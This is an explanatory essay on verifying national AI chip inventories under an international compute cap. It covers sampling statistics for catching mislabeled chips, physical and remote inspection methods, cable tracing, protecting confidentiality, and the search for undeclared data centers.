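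MIRI's working draft uses the same order for checking what chips compute. The owner commits to all its evidence, and the verifier then challenges a random sample. The draft assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden, which means escaping detection in every draw, since a single false row would expose the cheating. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

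Drawing slots of the tree directly would reveal the size of the fleet. The example party's long record has about 2.1 million slots for 210,000 chips, so nine out of ten are empty. The verifier would need to draw about 1,200 slots to reach 122 chips, and could then use the share of empty slots to estimate the total number of chips to within about 17%.

A small additional circuit prevents this. It numbers the filled rows in the order of the tree, divides a large random number by the hidden number of chips, and shows that the party opened the row whose number equals the remainder. For example, if the party has 7 chips and the random number is 1,000, the remainder is 6, so the party opens the sixth filled row. A remainder of 0 stands for the seventh. The verifier sees a random chip and doesn't learn how many there are.

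### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the example party lists 5,102 of its 20,000 B200s as A100s. A B200 counts as 2.275 H100-equivalents and an A100 as 0.315, so each false label lowers the declared total by 1.96, and together they lower it by 10,000, from 153,370 to 143,370. The party could then buy 10,000 H100s and still declare 153,370, although its real total would be 163,370, which is over the cap.

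Before that purchase, *m* = 5,102 of the *N* = 210,000 rows are false, or 2.43%. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, and *n* independent draws all miss them with that probability raised to the power *n*. The chance of finding at least one false row is therefore

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^n \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - m/N)}$$

For a 95% chance, *n* is 121.8, so the inspectors need to check 122 chips. They can spread the checks over time. If they check 30 chips a quarter, the chance is 52% in the first quarter and about 95% by the end of the year, provided the party keeps the false labels.

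The inspectors would need 266 draws here instead of 122 if the verifier tried to focus on the chips that count most by drawing each chip with a probability proportional to its declared rating. This is because the mislabeled chips have a declared total of only 5,102 × 0.315 = 1,607 H100-equivalents, or 1.12% of the declared total for all chips.

Financial auditors face this weakness in monetary-unit sampling, which gives every dollar in the accounts the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) explains that auditors use the method to sample large items that a company may have overstated. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* lists as a drawback that the method assumes the true amount is no greater than the recorded one. A company inflating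 its assets fits that assumption, but a party hiding computing power records less than it has.

Uniform draws are simpler than weighted ones and nearly as good. The verifier could instead reverse the weighting and draw each chip in proportion to the compute that a false label could hide, which is 1.96 for a declared A100 and zero for a declared B200. This would reduce the number of draws by only 23, to 99, and the circuit would have to prove that the party applied the weights correctly.

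#### The assumptions behind 122

The formula assumes independent draws. In practice, inspectors would avoid checking the same chip twice, but this makes almost no difference with so few draws from so many chips. Checking every chip in one randomly chosen rack would matter more, because a party that had mislabeled whole racks would then be much less likely to be caught.

It also assumes that inspectors always recognize a mislabeled chip. If they recognize only half of the mislabeled chips they draw, they need 246 draws. If they only read serial-number stickers, and the party has changed the stickers, no number of draws is enough.

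The verifier doesn't know the other two numbers in the formula, *m* and *N*. A cheater can hide the same capacity with fewer false rows by choosing a weaker label. Listing 4,706 B200s as H20s also hides 10,000 H100-equivalents, and finding one takes 133 draws. The size of the fleet matters more, because under the total cap a party could own as many as 1,067,000 H20s, and finding one of 5,102 false rows among that many chips would take about 625 draws. The example party could reduce this to 146 by proving that it has at most 250,000 chips.

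#### Wrong sites

A party could bring site D below the monitoring threshold by falsely listing 952 of D's Ascend chips at site C. Those rows are only 0.45% of the record, so finding one takes 660 draws.

Starting from the chips on the floor is much faster. Inspectors at site D pick chips at random and ask the party to open the row for each serial number. Of the 40,000 chips there, 952 have rows that place them at site C, so 125 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same visit would also expose chips that have no row. The agreement therefore has to let inspectors into sites below the monitoring threshold, at least occasionally.

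#### Honest mistakes

Large inventories contain errors. If one row in a thousand is wrong by accident, an inspection of 122 chips has an 11.5% chance of finding a mismatch even if the party isn't cheating. MIRI warns that a verifier will wreck the agreement if it treats every technical fault as a violation, and will deter nobody if it accepts every excuse. The draft calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that increases disclosure step by step until it establishes the cause of the mismatch.

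For a chip record, the inspectors could next make another 500 draws. A party with accidental errors in 0.1% of its rows would have at most one mismatch in most such samples, while the party with 5,102 mislabeled B200s would have about 12. The inspectors should also check the direction of the errors, because typing mistakes should overstate a chip's rating about as often as they understate it.

### Confirming what a chip is

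Serial-number stickers are poor evidence of what hardware a facility holds. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) describes an alleged scheme to send servers with controlled chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

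Based on the case, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recommend in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors check that the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved a label. Inspectors should also verify the identity of everyone who accompanies them, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The paper suggests screening chips by serial number first, then confirming the result with the cryptographic key inside a chip that is switched on.

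For that second check, inspectors should disconnect the machine from its network. Otherwise, a chip in another building could answer for the one in front of them. The key helps less with old hardware, since some types have no key that an inspector can query. A cheater is likely to falsely label its chips as one of these types, then claim that the missing reply is normal.

A short benchmark can fill part of this gap. Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns takes about 8.8 trillion operations. At peak 16-bit speed, an A100 needs about 28 milliseconds and a B200 about 4. If a chip declared as an A100 finishes in 5 milliseconds, it must be something faster. However, the owner can slow a B200 down until it also takes 28 milliseconds. Speed tests therefore expose replicas and weak chips declared as strong ones, but they can't rule out a strong chip declared as a weak one, which is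 the fraud that matters under a compute cap.

Power draw has the same limitation at the level of a single chip. A B200 can use up to 1,000 watts and an A100 up to 400, but a slowed B200 uses less. A meter on the whole site is harder to fool, because the owner can't keep its chips slow all year and still benefit from them. The 5,102 mislabeled B200s could draw about 3 megawatts more than the A100s in the record, which is about 6% of the roughly 48 megawatts that Site A's chips can use in all. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, large AI sites typically run at 60–80% of their power capacity on average, so a meter could reveal a site with twice its declared hardware but not a 6% difference.

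The most reliable test is to look at the silicon. An A100 has one large piece of silicon for computing and a B200 has two, so an inspector who removes the heat sink can tell them apart without running any software. An X-ray would avoid the risk of damaging the chip. Opening 122 chips a year is a modest burden for the example party, which owns 210,000. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, the example party would already be replacing about 945 chips a year.

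#### Checking without a visit

Visits are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider remote methods. In a random return request, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip, chosen by serial number, to an embassy or similar office. Under a treaty, the chip could go to a laboratory that both sides trust. The laboratory can test the chip's type well because it has more time and better equipment than inspectors on a visit. The request is a weak test of location, since the owner could have fetched the chip from any site within a day's drive, and it doesn't test the cluster label.

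Servers at known locations can roughly locate a networked chip by timing its replies. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers from the server. This can distinguish two sites in different regions but not two halls on opposite sides of a fence. It also can't locate stored chips, because a chip must be installed and connected to reply.

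Live video is the cheapest option after timing. Staff carry a camera to whichever rack the inspector names and perform small unscripted tasks, such as holding up a code, to show that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate video below visits because AI can now generate a convincing feed in real time. Video could still serve for routine checks if visits followed often enough that a party couldn't count on avoiding them.

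### Tracing the cables

A chip's cluster label is a claim about how the chip is connected, so inspectors who have identified the chip still have to check its network. They pick switches at random, compare every port with the party's list of links, follow the cables to the other end and confirm that ports declared empty are sealed.

Clusters contain far fewer switches than chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 256 "leaf" switches connect 8,192 chips and 36 "spine" switches connect the leaves. At that ratio, clusters A1 and A2 together would have about 1,900 leaf switches and 260 spine switches, though a real cluster of this size might need a third layer. Two clusters would normally join at the spine, so inspectors could check every spine switch and a random sample of the leaves.

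Inspectors can also watch the space between the clusters. Copper cables between racks work only up to about 3 meters, and the optical cables used for leaf switches reach roughly 50 meters. If A1 and A2 are in separate halls, a hidden connection has to pass through one of a limited number of ducts and wall openings, which inspectors can check. If the clusters share a hall, a hidden cable could run under any floor panel. The agreement could therefore require separate clusters to be in separate rooms, with seals on every cable entry that the record doesn't list.

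Such seals reveal tampering but don't prevent it. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for AI hardware, as it is for nuclear inspections, because full protection against a state isn't achievable. MIRI's draft calls for continuous monitoring of who enters a data center and which devices they touch. Someone would then notice if a party disconnected A1 from A2 for the inspection and reconnected them the next day. Periodic visits and seals alone would give weaker protection, since a party could try to copy the seals.

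### What the inspectors learn

The sample reveals part of what the zero-knowledge proof hid. In 122 uniform draws from an honest version of the example's record, about 35 chips would be A100s, 29 TPUs, 23 H100s, 17 Ascends, 12 B200s and 6 H20s. The verifier could then estimate that A100s make up 29% of the fleet, give or take 8 percentage points.

The site labels reveal even more. About 29% of the draws would fall on site B. If the verifier also estimated from B's power lines that the site held about 60,000 chips, it could conclude that the whole fleet had about 210,000. A large site will certainly appear in the sample, and even a small military site with 500 chips has a one in four chance of appearing. Repeated inspections make these estimates more precise.

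The simplest protection is for the party to open its rows only to an international team that is separate from the rival government. The team tells the rival how many chips it checked and how many mismatches it found. The rival then has to trust the team's report, and the party has to trust the team to keep everything else confidential. MIRI suggests choosing team members from diverse backgrounds, having them monitor one another, and letting only information agreed in advance leave the site.

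Managed access limits what the inspection team sees. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove papers before inspectors enter, as long as the inspectors can still check what they came for. A data center could cover the racks along the route, lend the inspectors its own cameras and measuring tools, and keep their phones outside. The benchmark would run on a machine with no customer data. An inspector needs to see one chip, its label and its cables, but not what the chip was computing earlier.

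Covering racks conflicts with picking chips from the floor, because inspectors can't choose freely among things they can't see. A numbered floor plan could be a compromise. A random number selects a rack position, the staff uncover that rack, and the inspectors check it. But the plan has to show every room, and the inspectors need to measure the building to confirm this. They will then know roughly how many racks the building holds, though for a large site, satellite images have probably shown about as much already.

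Parties can also choose less intrusive methods where these are good enough. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as invasive, requests to return chips as relatively invasive, and reply timing as not invasive. The operator of a small secret site might send chips out for testing and allow a visit only after a mismatch. However, this would leave the site and cluster labels mostly unchecked.

### Chips at undeclared sites

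Inspections at declared sites can't find chips in an undeclared building. Cooling equipment is the main sign of such a building, and Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small one would have to be to escape notice.

| H100-equivalents | Visible from above | Compared with the example's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large industrial power and cooling load | Above the site cap of 90,000 |
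| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | Below the monitoring threshold of 25,000 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 0.6% of the total cap |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 0.06% of the total cap |

Their detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes that nobody tries to hide the site. A building of that capacity covers about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers on such a small building stands out. The limit rests on a single analysis of satellite images, in which the classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better.

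They find that if the owner does try to hide the site, even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. The example's monitoring threshold, cluster cap and site cap all fall within that range. With a hidden site of 100,000 in addition to its declared chips, the example party would have 253,370 H100-equivalents, 58% above the total cap, and every proof would still pass.

This also limits how useful more row checks can be. Drawing 1,000 chips instead of 122 would let inspectors detect a mislabeling fraud of about 1,200 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A cheater would then do better to put 10,000 in a disguised building. Once inspectors can detect mislabeling as small as the smallest site that satellites reliably detect, more money should go to searching for sites.

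#### Ways to hide a large site

A data center is easiest to disguise as a facility that normally uses a lot of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. The two could look alike from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite photographs show substations, generators and cooling equipment well enough for a broad estimate of capacity, but can't show the chips inside. It adds that smaller data centers may sit in existing buildings without any of these features.

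Teague and colleagues also consider a more exotic option, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would need about 150 to 200 megawatts, which a submarine cable can deliver, and the sea would cool it. Its heat would probably be invisible from above except in shallow, calm water. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Many network faults require someone to unplug and clean a connector. Building the site would also require large pressure vessels and specialized cable ships, of which there are only about 60 worldwide. Teague and colleagues think underground or disguised sites on land are more likely.

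People may be a better source than satellites, because a large hidden site needs builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs and interviews, which need little new technology, but caution that their value depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A military site with a few hundred vetted staff would be hard to expose this way.

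#### How many chips could be missing

World sales figures give a rough upper limit on hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. These figures count H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents and calls that roughly a quarter of the world's total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners whom Epoch AI doesn't name individually. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, more than six times the example's total cap.

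Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns chips but not where they are. A separate project, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, tracks locations. It began in November 2025 with 13 US sites that held about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A small group using public sources reached this coverage in under a year, though mostly for companies that weren't hiding, so governments could presumably locate much of the remainder.

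#### Tracking new chips

The main proposed solution to hidden sites is to track new chips from the factory so that none can reach them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because the supply chain depends on so few companies. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced factories. The search for hidden sites would then only need to cover chips made before the agreement.

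Tracking keeps the gap from growing but closes it slowly. Caps slow everyone else's growth too, so hidden chips keep most of their relative importance, whereas without caps they would soon become a small share of the world's fast-growing total. Failures would not shrink the hidden stock much either, since a site with 100,000 chips would lose only about 450 a year at an annual failure rate of 0.45%. The arrangement also requires each side to believe that the other is tracking its own factories honestly, a question Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

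Old sales records can help inspectors find chips made before tracking began. The draft agreement lets international inspectors check limited samples of sales data instead of complete records. Suppose the example party's record contains 210,000 chips but omits another 10,000 H100s. If the inspectors drew chips at random from a complete list of sales to the party and asked the party to open the row for each, 65 draws would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

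Sampling chip sales to find facilities works only if the sales list names the true buyer. In one alleged smuggling case, the paperwork for about $2.5 billion of servers listed a company in Southeast Asia as the buyer, so a sample of sales to Chinese buyers would have missed them. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China and cites an estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were smuggled into the country in 2024.
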